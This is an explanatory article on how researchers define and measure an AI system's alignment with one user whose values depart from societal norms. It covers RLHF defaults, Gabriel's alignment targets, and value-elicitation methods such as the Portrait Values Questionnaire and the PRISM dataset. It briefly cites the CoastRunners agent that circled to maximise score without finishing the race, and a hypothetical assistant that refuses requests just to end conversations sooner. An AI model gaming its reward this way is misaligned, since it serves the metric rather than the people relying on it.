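# Measuring whether an AI system is aligned with a user whose values differ from society's

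## What it means for an AI system to be aligned with one person

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act on the goals and values people want them to. Much of this research is about people in general or does not specify which people. Individual alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour fits what one user intends or values. This becomes difficult to measure when the user's values differ from those of the people around them. Most of the direct evidence concerns language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

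Suppose an engineer, Marta, works in an office where people criticise each other indirectly. She thinks colleagues should correct one another openly, in the meeting, and wants to be corrected that way herself. When a coworker's slide has a wrong figure on it, she asks a chatbot how to raise the error, and it suggests telling the coworker privately afterwards. That advice suits most people in her office, but it may be wrong for Marta, whose preference is reasonable though unusual there. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) uses a similar case to introduce the clash between a cultural norm and a personal preference.

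Her request involves a value, a goal, a preference and an intention. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, found that researchers often use these terms interchangeably. Marta's *value* is candour. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) adopts a social-science definition of values as fairly abstract priorities that guide a person across many situations, so candour should also show when Marta comments on a friend's novel. Her *goal* is what she is trying to achieve, which here is to get the figure fixed before a client sees it. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes, and she ranks open correction above a private word. Her *intention* is what she means the chatbot to do with this particular message, perhaps to draft two plain sentences that she can say aloud.

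People can share a preference without sharing the value behind it. Someone else in the office might share Marta's preference for speaking up in the meeting because it is quicker, without caring about candour at all. A chatbot that inferred a love of candour from that person's request would misjudge what they wanted the next time.

A person with an unusual value usually has the ordinary ones too. Marta may care about her coworker's feelings, but less than she cares about candour. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, which treats none of them as good or bad in itself. The values conflict with one another, so no answer can fully serve all of them, and fitting an answer to a person means respecting that person's trade-offs. A value profile records those trade-offs by listing how important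 each of several values is to a person, relative to their other values.

### What people do and what they think others approve of

The custom in Marta's office is a *societal norm*, a shared expectation in a stated population about how people should or do behave. Some accounts equate norms with what people regularly do, and others with beliefs about what people should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry, either one alone explains at best part of why people conform.

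In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of two expectations. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and prefer to follow it if and only if they hold two beliefs. The first, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people expect them to follow it and may sanction them if they don't.

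A social norm can exist even if nobody likes it. Bicchieri cites interviews with Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Social psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases like this, where people all behave alike in public but misjudge each other's private attitudes. It can sustain a norm that most people dislike.

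Marta's office could be such a place. Perhaps everyone hints but privately wishes the others would speak plainly. Marta would then depart from what her colleagues do and what they think the others approve of, but hardly at all from what they want. An evaluation that measured only the office's behaviour would record her as an outlier.

For this reason, Borah and colleagues asked 200 online participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would personally do in each scenario and what people would consider socially appropriate. Participants in Brazil and India were more willing to put personal preference first than they thought was socially appropriate, while those in the United States and South Africa were less willing. The gap was modest overall, and 200 participants are too few to settle much about five countries, but the two questions clearly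 measure different things.

### Deviation from whom?

Deviation is the distance between a user's norm and the norm of a reference population, so it is undefined until the population is specified. Under Bicchieri's definition, the same rule can be a norm in one population and not in another, and a population can range from a few people to a nation. Marta's norms may differ from those of her office but be typical of engineers, or be unusual in her country but normal in her family.

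Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 alignment papers from computational linguistics and found that the papers often did not adequately define the target population. They advise researchers to state what is being aligned, to what, and for whom.

When researchers do name a population, a country is a convenient but coarse choice. Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more common of two options, and found it lowest when people judged scenarios set in their own country. One explanation, from earlier psychological research, is that people see more variety inside their own group than in groups they know less well. Whatever the cause, a national norm can look firmer when outsiders describe it than when locals do, so how unusual a user appears depends partly on whom the evaluator asked.

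### How pooled feedback produces a default

When a chatbot has been told nothing about a user such as Marta, it answers with its default behaviour, a good part of which comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. They then show annotators pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

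The reward model commonly rests on an equation called the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. For a prompt x and two answers A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

where r is the score. The bigger the gap between the scores, the more likely an annotator is to pick A. The score depends on the prompt and the answer, and no term stands for the person doing the choosing.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from customer feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

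*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a simpler case. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. Training on the pooled judgments pushes the model towards directness, which suits the 40% poorly. Pooling in effect treats the minority's judgments as noise, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that attributes disagreement among annotators partly to real differences in values.

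When annotators split 60/40 in favour of directness, the trained model often won't be direct 60% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that if training only maximises the reward, a 51/49 split is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. They call this extreme case preference collapse, and it can happen even when the reward model captures the annotators' preferences perfectly.

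The penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens this effect more as its strength, β, increases. If the starting model is equally likely to answer directly or not, the odds of a direct answer after ideal training are (60/40)^(1/β). When β is 1, the model answers directly 60% of the time, which matches the annotators. The figure rises to 69% when β is 0.5 and 98% when β is 0.1. Real starting models favor one kind of answer, and the penalty carries that bias into the finished model.

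When there are more than two possible answers, the default may not be the majority's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted in this way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average rate of winning against the alternatives. Add a third option to the example. The 60% like a blunt answer best, then one with a single caveat, then one with many. The 40% like a single caveat best, then many, and a blunt answer least. The blunt answer beats each rival 60% of the time. The single-caveat answer beats the blunt one 40% of the time and the heavily caveated one always, for an average of 70%, so it ranks first although most annotators prefer the blunt one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns of both dissatisfied majorities and rare preferences lost in averaging. An evaluator therefore has to observe a model's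 default directly, since a poll of the annotators won't reliably reveal it.

Gârbacea points out that a user with minority preferences on formality, level of detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Marta, for example, might like her advice casual, short and blunt. A model tuned to the opposite preferences would give her a long, formal answer that recommends tact. Fixing only the formality would leave the other two problems.

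Partial misfits could be common. If people split 60/40 on each of three dimensions, and the splits were independent, about 6% of people would be in the minority on all three and about 22% would be in the majority on all three. A default that always followed the majority would fully suit only that 22%. Real preferences surely correlate, which would change both numbers, and Gârbacea's percentages are an illustration in a position paper rather than a measurement.

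### Alignment with a person, a group or society

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates two ideas that much alignment work assumes. The first is that a system serving one person is aligned when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences. The second extends this to a system serving many people, which should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. Developers use pooled feedback to pursue the aggregate goal, so the resulting system unsurprisingly fits some individuals badly.

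Alignment with a group falls between alignment with a person and with society, and can be a poor substitute for alignment with the person. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) warns that sorting people into demographic groups risks stereotyping them or obscuring individual differences. A chatbot that adjusted to Marta's nationality might recommend the quiet word even more firmly.

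*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* when its goals are consistent with its operator's, even if pursuing them harms other people. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. In the paper's example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. If Mark learns of this and carries on, social alignment has failed. If the polarisation dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and its effects could be identical in both cases, so identifying which kind of alignment failed requires knowing what Mark wanted, which nobody can infer from the system's output.

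By "operator", Korinek and Balwit mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, which for a commercial chatbot is mainly the company. A chatbot could serve its company's goals very well but Marta's badly, so direct alignment in their sense doesn't guarantee individual alignment with a user.

Society's preferences are also incomplete. Korinek and Balwit argue that they form only a partial ordering, meaning that people broadly agree on how to rank some choices but have no common ranking of others, and that larger groups generally agree on less. An office may have a settled view on correcting coworkers in public, but a whole country probably doesn't, and humanity certainly doesn't. So a chatbot that helps Marta speak up can break with her office's custom without violating social alignment at the national level, though the same would not hold if she wanted help humiliating her coworker.

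### Why agreement hides the answer

When the user and society agree, a model that understands the user gives the same answer as one that only follows convention, so a correct answer in those cases is no evidence that the model is aligned with the user.

The overlap between one person's values and society's is large. Jiang and colleagues gave language models 200 statements reflecting a real person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, and asked them to pick that person's answers to other questions. On the version with broader answer options, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about 63% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer worldwide, without any information about the person, was right about 65% of the time.

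GPT-4o is an old model, and its score is weak evidence about current ones, but the 65% doesn't depend on any model because it reflects how often people give the common answer. Jiang and colleagues chose their 800 test respondents for demographic balance, not for unusual views, so a model that follows convention could do much worse on someone like Marta and still have a respectable average score.

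Evaluators therefore need conflict cases, which are test items where the user's norm and the societal norm call for different answers. Asking a chatbot about the slide might reveal whether it has understood Marta, but asking whether she should thank a coworker for good work won't, because both norms call for the same answer.

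## Choosing what to measure: instructions, intentions, preferences or values

To score a conflict case, an evaluator has to decide whether the AI system should have followed the user's words, what they meant by them, what they usually choose, or what they care about. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example where these differ. A supervisor goes away and leaves a digital assistant to handle their email. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The supervisor values consistency and has turned down such requests before. The assistant has these precedents but not the values behind them, so it sends a polite refusal that cites the supervisor's rules. The supervisor would have said yes, because in an emergency this serious, care for the student outweighs the rule.

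Suppose the supervisor, Ruth, has colleagues who grant almost any extension. Ruth thinks this is unfair to students who meet the deadline, and she has refused every request so far, none of which involved an emergency. Ana is the student with the family emergency. Another student, Ben, just wants an extra week. Ruth would grant Ana's request and refuse Ben's, while her colleagues would grant both and the assistant refuses both.

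### Gabriel's six targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could be aligned with. The table applies them to the assistant's two emails, assuming Ruth told it to answer extension requests "according to my rules" and meant that it should decide as she would. The last of the six, values, has two rows because Gabriel's definition covers what is right "as defined by the individual or society", and Ruth disagrees with her department.

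| Target | What the assistant should follow | Refusing Ana | Refusing Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Ruth told it to do | Pass | Pass |
| Expressed intentions | What Ruth meant | Fail | Pass |
| Revealed preferences | What Ruth's behaviour shows she prefers | Pass | Pass |
| Informed preferences | What Ruth would want if she were rational and informed | Fail | Pass |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for Ruth | Unclear | Unclear |
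| Values, as Ruth defines them | What Ruth thinks is right | Fail | Pass |
| Values, as her department defines them | What her colleagues think is right | Fail | Fail |

Gabriel objects that a system can follow instructions too literally. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent that learned to maximise its score went round in circles, scoring highly without finishing the race. Intentions are closer to what people want, but they can be incomplete. Ruth may not have thought about emergencies when she wrote her instruction. If so, the evaluator has no specific intention to check the assistant's reply to Ana against and has to use Ruth's values instead.

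Revealed preferences have a similar gap. Gabriel points out that they give reliable information only about choices people face in real life, so they are weakest for rare situations such as emergencies. Ruth's record contains nothing like Ana's request, and the "pass" in the table comes from treating Ana as one more student who missed a deadline.

How an evaluator judges Ruth's well-being depends on which goods they count and how much weight they give each one. Refusing Ben protects Ruth's time but may annoy her colleagues. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than about which goals are rational. But what they agree on is basics like health and security, which don't determine how Ruth should answer Ben.

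An evaluator needs to test an assistant on both students' requests to tell whether it understands Ruth. An assistant that understands her helps Ana and refuses Ben, while one that copies precedent refuses both and one that follows the department's custom helps both. The assistant that follows custom would also pass a test that used only Ana's request, and the one that copies precedent would also pass a test that used only Ben's.

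### Trying to do what the user wants

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a different target, which he describes in an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). He calls a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its users want it to do. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an honest mistake doesn't make a system misaligned. If the assistant refused Ana because it believed Ruth would want that, it was intent aligned but badly informed. If it refused Ben only because refusals end conversations sooner, it was not intent aligned, even though Ruth would have approved of that email.

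The emails would read the same in either case, so an evaluator can't establish intent alignment from them alone. Individual alignment concerns behaviour, so the refusal to Ana counts as a failure whatever the motive. The motive still matters for fixing the problem, because an assistant that tried and failed to please Ruth needs better information about her, while one that wasn't trying needs different training.

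Ruth also has goals that she doesn't want the assistant to pursue. She hopes Ana's family recovers, but she hasn't asked the assistant to phone them. A system that pursued all of her goals could overstep her intentions.

### The dispute over preferences

Most researchers who measure alignment use preferences, for good practical reasons. When a person picks one of two draft replies, evaluators can record the choice and compare it across people and models without first settling what a value is. Economists have long treated preference satisfaction as a stand-in for welfare, and Li (2026) traces this tradition into current alignment methods in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Even *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which argues against targeting preferences, accepts that matching them is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how they trade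 quality against cost.

Its main objection is that preferences leave out the reasons behind them, which an evaluator needs in order to predict what someone would want in a new case. Ruth's past refusals fit both a concern for fairness and a dislike of paperwork, which could lead to different predictions for Ana.

People may also have no preference to measure. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a richer country without political freedom may neither prefer one nor consider them equal. A test that forces a choice will still record a ranking. Li cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

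*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that developers typically ask annotators how well a response follows instructions or how harmless it is, not which response they would want for themselves. An evaluator who reuses existing preference data to study what individual users want is therefore often misreading it.

Real choices avoid that problem, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that people click on links that neither benefit them nor reflect their values. Preferences also differ by time horizon and level of abstraction. Ruth may want to finish her email quickly today and to be a fair teacher over her career. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that when preferences have several layers like this, it is unclear which should have authority.

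One reply to critics is that a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to what a system does, could represent any of Gabriel's targets with minor modifications. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes this point but adds that a reward function may not be the best way to represent norms. That seems right, but knowing that a reward function can represent a target doesn't help an evaluator who has only Ruth's past refusals work out which scores fit her.

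A better reply is that evaluators can design the choices. They could show Ruth a series of requests, from a mild cold to a death in the family, and see where she switches from no to yes. Then they could keep the emergency the same and vary the amount of paperwork. If that made no difference to her answers, dislike of paperwork would be a poor explanation for her refusals. This method uses her preferences as evidence about a value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* allows that use, since it describes elicited preferences as information about what people care about and objects to treating them as the target.

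The paper's own target for general-purpose assistants is the ideal of a good assistant, spelled out in standards that the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant doesn't assume that a preference carries over from one context to another, so it might have left Ana's email unanswered and asked Ruth. A test that accepts only "grant" or "refuse" couldn't give credit for asking. Negotiated standards are risky for an unusual user, though. The ideal includes respect for the user's own values, but if Ruth's colleagues dominated the negotiation, they might decide that good assistants are lenient about deadlines.

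### Correcting a user's mistakes without correcting the user

Informed preferences are attractive because people make mistakes. Suppose Ruth refuses extensions partly because she wrongly believes the university forbids them. Few people would want an assistant to preserve that error. But to measure what Ruth would want if she were informed and rational, someone has to decide which of her choices are errors, and they can't do that from her behaviour alone.

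A common model of imperfect choice shows why. It assumes that the probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ e^(k·U(c))

where U(c) is the value the person expects from the choice, and k is how reliably they pick what they value more. When k is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always pick the best option. Now reverse the sign of both U and k. Their product doesn't change, so neither do the predictions. A Ruth who likes being strict and usually acts on it fits the data exactly as well as a Ruth who hates being strict and reliably acts against her own wishes. The second account is absurd, but an assumption about people rules it out, not the data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either.

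Idealisation therefore always brings in something from outside a person's preferences. Gabriel calls it a "corrective lens or filter" on the preferences people actually show. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that correcting preferences for bias, which produces "laundered" preferences, depends on normative concepts that preferences don't contain.

How much this matters depends on the filter. A modest filter corrects factual errors and bad reasoning about how to reach a goal. It would correct Ruth's belief about university rules but not change her commitment to fairness. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher David Hume, notes that such a filter is compatible with any goal, including harmful ones.

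Some philosophers want a stronger filter that also judges the goals. Gabriel describes a person who spends their life counting the blades of grass in a field, at the expense of their health and relationships. On the stronger view, this is irrational because the goal is worthless. Gabriel considers that conception of rationality too contested to serve as an alignment target. It is especially unsuitable for measuring alignment with unusual users, because it can exclude unusual goals like the grass-counter's.

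Evaluators can do the same thing without relying on a philosophical theory. Suppose one of Ruth's colleagues writes the answer key by asking what she would want for Ben "on reflection". The colleague may sincerely believe that any teacher who thought about it would give him the week, and so mark "grant" as the correct answer. An assistant that ignores Ruth and follows custom would then get full marks for understanding her.

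### Telling an error from a commitment

The most direct evidence comes from correcting the suspected mistake and asking again. If Ruth still refuses Ben after reading the university's actual rules, a false belief about them doesn't explain her refusal. Her reaction to the assistant's emails would also be evidence, since she would disown the refusal to Ana but stand by the refusal to Ben.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation, on the theory that many apparent biases come from limited time and attention. Ruth's conduct elsewhere is also evidence of what she values. If she cares about consistency, she should hold herself to deadlines too, even when that puts her at a disadvantage. If she applies the rule only to students who annoy her, it seems less like a commitment.

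None of these checks is decisive. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people with few opportunities can become reconciled to having little. Their modest wishes might survive new information and long reflection and still be a product of deprivation. A choice can also reflect constraints rather than values. Li notes that circumstances can keep people from acting on their values. For example, a former head of department may have ordered Ruth to refuse everyone. Gabriel and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offer conceptual arguments here, not experiments on people with unusual values, so how well these checks would work in practice is an open question.

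An evaluator should apply the same checks to common values as to unusual ones. Ruth's colleagues might grant extensions out of kindness, or to avoid arguments. An evaluator who asks only Ruth to justify herself is assuming that the department is right.

### Does the score measure what its name says?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what it is named for. Hegemann and colleagues argue that calling a score "alignment" requires an explicit definition and evidence that the score fits it. Suppose Ruth refused everyone in her old email, and an evaluator tests how often assistants reproduce those decisions and calls the result "alignment with Ruth's values". An assistant that refuses everyone would score 100%. The score measures agreement with her past decisions well enough, but calling it alignment with her values would be misleading.

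In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. They also found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% didn't refer to any specific group of people whose values the AI system should follow.

The percentages depend on how Smart and colleagues selected papers. They began with four influential papers, mostly about training models on human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that treated values as a central topic. Papers that cite work on human feedback are likely to use preferences, so the 82% may not hold for the whole field.

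The 79% figure has a different weakness, which is that pairs of annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. They would have agreed about 67% of the time if they had labelled papers at random, marking 79% of them as leaving values undefined. They agreed more often, 85.5% of the time, on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles.

A differently chosen sample supports the general finding. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 papers, most of them from a database search, and found that definitions of value alignment varied widely and were often shallow or missing.

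*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) defines values as desirable goals associated with actions, but its formula uses "value-based revealed preference", a number from −1 to 1 for how much an agent prefers one state of the world to another with respect to some value. The formula scores a rule of behaviour by averaging the changes in preference over every step of every path the rule allows. In the paper's example, a self-driving car can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. A rule of driving fast when it is safe to do so scores about −0.22 for safety, while always driving slowly scores 0 because the car stays safe and nothing changes.

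A car that stayed in the accident state would also score 0, because the formula measures whether things get better or worse, not whether they are good. The example also assumes the preference numbers are known, but finding them is most of the difficulty with a real person. Barez and Torr acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the method empirically.

Validating a measure of alignment would mean checking that its score changes when alignment does and stays the same when only something else changes. Hegemann and colleagues built a questionnaire on how aligned users think a system is and compared it with existing measures of trust and other reactions, since a person can trust a system that doesn't share their priorities. Ruth, for example, might trust an assistant because it is polite and predictable. A valid score for alignment with her values should rise if the assistant starts helping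 Ana and fall if it starts helping Ben as well.

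## Finding out what the user's own norms are

To test whether an assistant understands Ruth, researchers need a record of her norms that doesn't come from the assistant. They call this record the ground truth, although for values it is always an estimate. They mostly get it from four sources.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ruth's ratings of general statements about what matters | A score for each value on a fixed list | Her value may not be on the list, or she may describe the person she would like to be |
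| Ratings of answers | Her scores for answers that models wrote | An ordering of those answers | Her scores mix values with style, and no answer on offer may suit her |
| Reflective dialogue | Her judgements of examples, with reasons | A description of her norm that a model can apply to new examples | The dialogue may change her mind |
| Past conversations | What she has already written to a chatbot | Guesses about her traits and values | She may never have mentioned what matters most to her |

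### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the 19 values in Schwartz's theory with 57 one-sentence items, three for each value. Each item describes someone, such as a woman who thinks it is important never to annoy anyone. Respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that this format assumes people can recognise their values in someone else even if they have never put them into words. Most people finish in four to eight minutes.

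The values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, while pursuing one value tends to get in the way of pursuing those on the opposite side. The table lists the values in order around the circle, so the values in its last and first rows are also neighbours.

| Part of the circle | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring for people close to you; being dependable; equality and justice; tolerance; protecting nature |
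| On the border | Humility |
| Conservation | Not upsetting people; obeying rules; tradition; a safe society; personal safety |
| On the border | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Self-enhancement | Power over people; power over resources; achievement |
| On the border | Hedonism |
| Openness to change | Stimulation; freedom of action; freedom of thought |

Candour, which Marta cares about so much, has no score of its own. It might show up indirectly, as a low score for not upsetting people and a high one for freedom of thought, but plenty of people with those scores would keep quiet in a meeting.

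A researcher scores the questionnaire by averaging the three ratings for each value and then subtracting the person's average rating across all 57 items, a step called centring. Suppose Ruth takes a shortened version that covers only four values, and her colleague Tom rates every item one point lower than she does.

| Value | Ruth's ratings | Ruth's average | Ruth, centred | Tom's average | Tom, centred |
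|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality and justice | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | +2 | 5 | +2 |
| Caring | 5, 6, 4 | 5 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| Not upsetting people | 3, 2, 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Stimulation | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Ruth's ratings average 4 overall and Tom's average 3, so they end up with identical profiles. This is intentional, because some people rate almost any statement highly. Schwartz also argues that a person's other characteristics usually depend on trade-offs between values, which makes relative priorities more useful than absolute ones.

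But Tom may really care less about all four. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) suggests that people with higher average ratings may be more "value-guided" in general. In a survey of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, a person's average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. This is some evidence for the idea, but a habit of giving high ratings could produce the same correlations, since people rated their own well-being too.

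Centring also makes each score depend on the others. If Ruth took up rock climbing and her average for stimulation rose from 2 to 6, her overall average would rise to 5 and her score for justice would drop from +2 to +1, even though she cared about justice as much as before. With all 19 values, the drop would be only about 0.2. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores.

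The questionnaire works well for comparing groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. It is less precise for individuals. Schwartz gives an average reliability of 0.72 for the 19 values, where 1 would mean no measurement error. By the standard formula, the typical error in one person's score is √(1 − 0.72), or about 0.53 standard deviations, which is about half the typical spread between people. One moderately unusual score is therefore weak evidence that a user is unusual. People also don't always give the same answers twice, which limits how well any method can predict them.

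Even a perfectly measured profile wouldn't be enough to determine what Ruth wants done. Justice ranks above caring in hers, yet she would still grant Ana's extension. The items are deliberately written without context, so they can't show where one value starts to outweigh another.

### Ratings of answers

Asking people to rate a chatbot's answers gets closer to the behaviour an evaluator wants to test. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI models to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Kirk and colleagues asked each person to hold two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community or country disagree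 on.

Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and then kept talking to the model they had rated highest.

Because each rating is linked to a profile, researchers can tell an answer that everyone found mediocre from one that some people loved and others hated. They can also check whether people disagree only because they ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues found groups of prompts with the same meaning, including one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Participants' preferences still differed when they asked the same question. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of giving the answer a participant liked best of those on screen.

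Working out why someone gave a rating is much harder. Participants tended to score longer answers higher and refusals lower, but such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The rest reflects participants' values, but also the topic, how much information the model had about it, and how each person used the slider. The dataset has about 45 ratings per person, spread over topics that the person chose. If Ruth had asked about deadlines and Marta about gardening, comparing their scores would reveal little about how their values differ.

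Ratings also depend on which answers people see. If all four models told Marta to have a quiet word with her coworker, she would give her highest score to the version she minded least. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by asking participants to write what was missing from each conversation. When a user's preferred answer never appeared, those comments may be more useful than the scores.

### Reflective dialogue

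Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that asks people for their reasons. They call it Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. Their main example is a simple farming game with four orchards, each owned by a different character. The user watches one character move around collecting apples and garbage, and decides whether it is behaving respectfully. The process has four steps:

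1. The system sorts more than 1,000 recordings of the game into clusters of similar behaviour and shows the user a typical one from each. The user explains in one to three sentences whether the character was respectful.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, guesses what the user's judgements depend on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things to consider, such as whether the character steals apples. The user responds, and can go back and reassess the first recordings.
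3. The model uses this information to label new recordings. The system picks the one where the model's probabilities for "respectful" and "not respectful" are closest, and asks the user to explain it. The full design repeats this until the model is confident enough about every recording, but the studies limited participants to one round.
4. All the explanations go into a prompt, which the model uses to label further recordings as the user would. Developers could then use those labels to train an AI agent, although Blair and colleagues stopped short of that.

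Blair and colleagues ran two studies with people from their own university. The first, on respect, had 21 participants. The second had nine, who decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve in an unavoidable accident. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers kept 20 of these for testing. They compared the full dialogue with a version that used only the explanations from step 1. They also trained small neural networks on 30 labels per person, either separately for each participant or on everyone's labels together.

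| Method | Respect | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Step 1 only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The respect figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful cases with the accuracy on disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%. The car figures are ordinary accuracy.

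The network trained on everyone's labels had 630 examples, but it predicted respect no better than guessing. People meant different things by the word. Blair and colleagues counted 12 features that participants used to judge respect, and only one pair of participants used the same set. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features.

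People agreed more about the cars, and the pooled network beat the dialogue by 12 points on them. But the networks learned from far more examples than the dialogue, which used only six per person. Dialogue seems most promising when people disagree and examples are scarce, as is usually the case for a user with unusual values. Neither study recruited people for their unusual values, and nine participants is a very small sample.

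Reflection may not account for all of the gain over step 1, because the full version also included the user's explanation from step 3. The dialogue also changed what people thought, which is a bigger difficulty. Several participants started with a simple idea of respect, such as staying out of other people's space, and revised it after seeing more examples or reading the model's suggestions.

Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so the 68% measures agreement with the norm they held by then. That is fine if a suggestion helped someone notice what they already cared about. But if it led someone with an unusual idea of respect to adopt a more conventional one, the test would count that as a success too. Having participants also label a few scenarios before the dialogue would show how far they had moved.

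Simulated users can't be persuaded in this way. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to play users with fixed hidden preferences, and tested whether four other models could uncover them by asking questions. Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and how much was hidden. In one conversation, a user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurant recommendations in Mumbai. A small Qwen model asked about regional dishes and festivals before asking about dietary restrictions in its fifth question. Current models are much stronger than the ones tested, but a simulated user who truthfully reports a ready-made preference is also much easier to question than a person who is still working out what they think.

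### Inferring values from past conversations

Chat histories already exist, so using them takes none of the user's time. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with a friendly chatbot for about a month. The chatbot's instructions didn't mention values. A language model then read each person's messages and filled in the 57-item questionnaire on their behalf.

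On average, the model gave the same rating as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that answered 4 to everything would be within one point of anyone who chose 3, 4 or 5. The two sets of value scores correlated at about 0.58. When participants compared charts of the two sets without knowing which was which, 75% thought the chart from their own questionnaire represented them better.

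The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. It also treated values people hadn't mentioned as unimportant to them. One man gave a 5 to wanting his country to be secure and stable, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought the subject up. After reading the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. A chatbot could likewise underestimate how much religion matters to a devout user who only asks it about spreadsheets.

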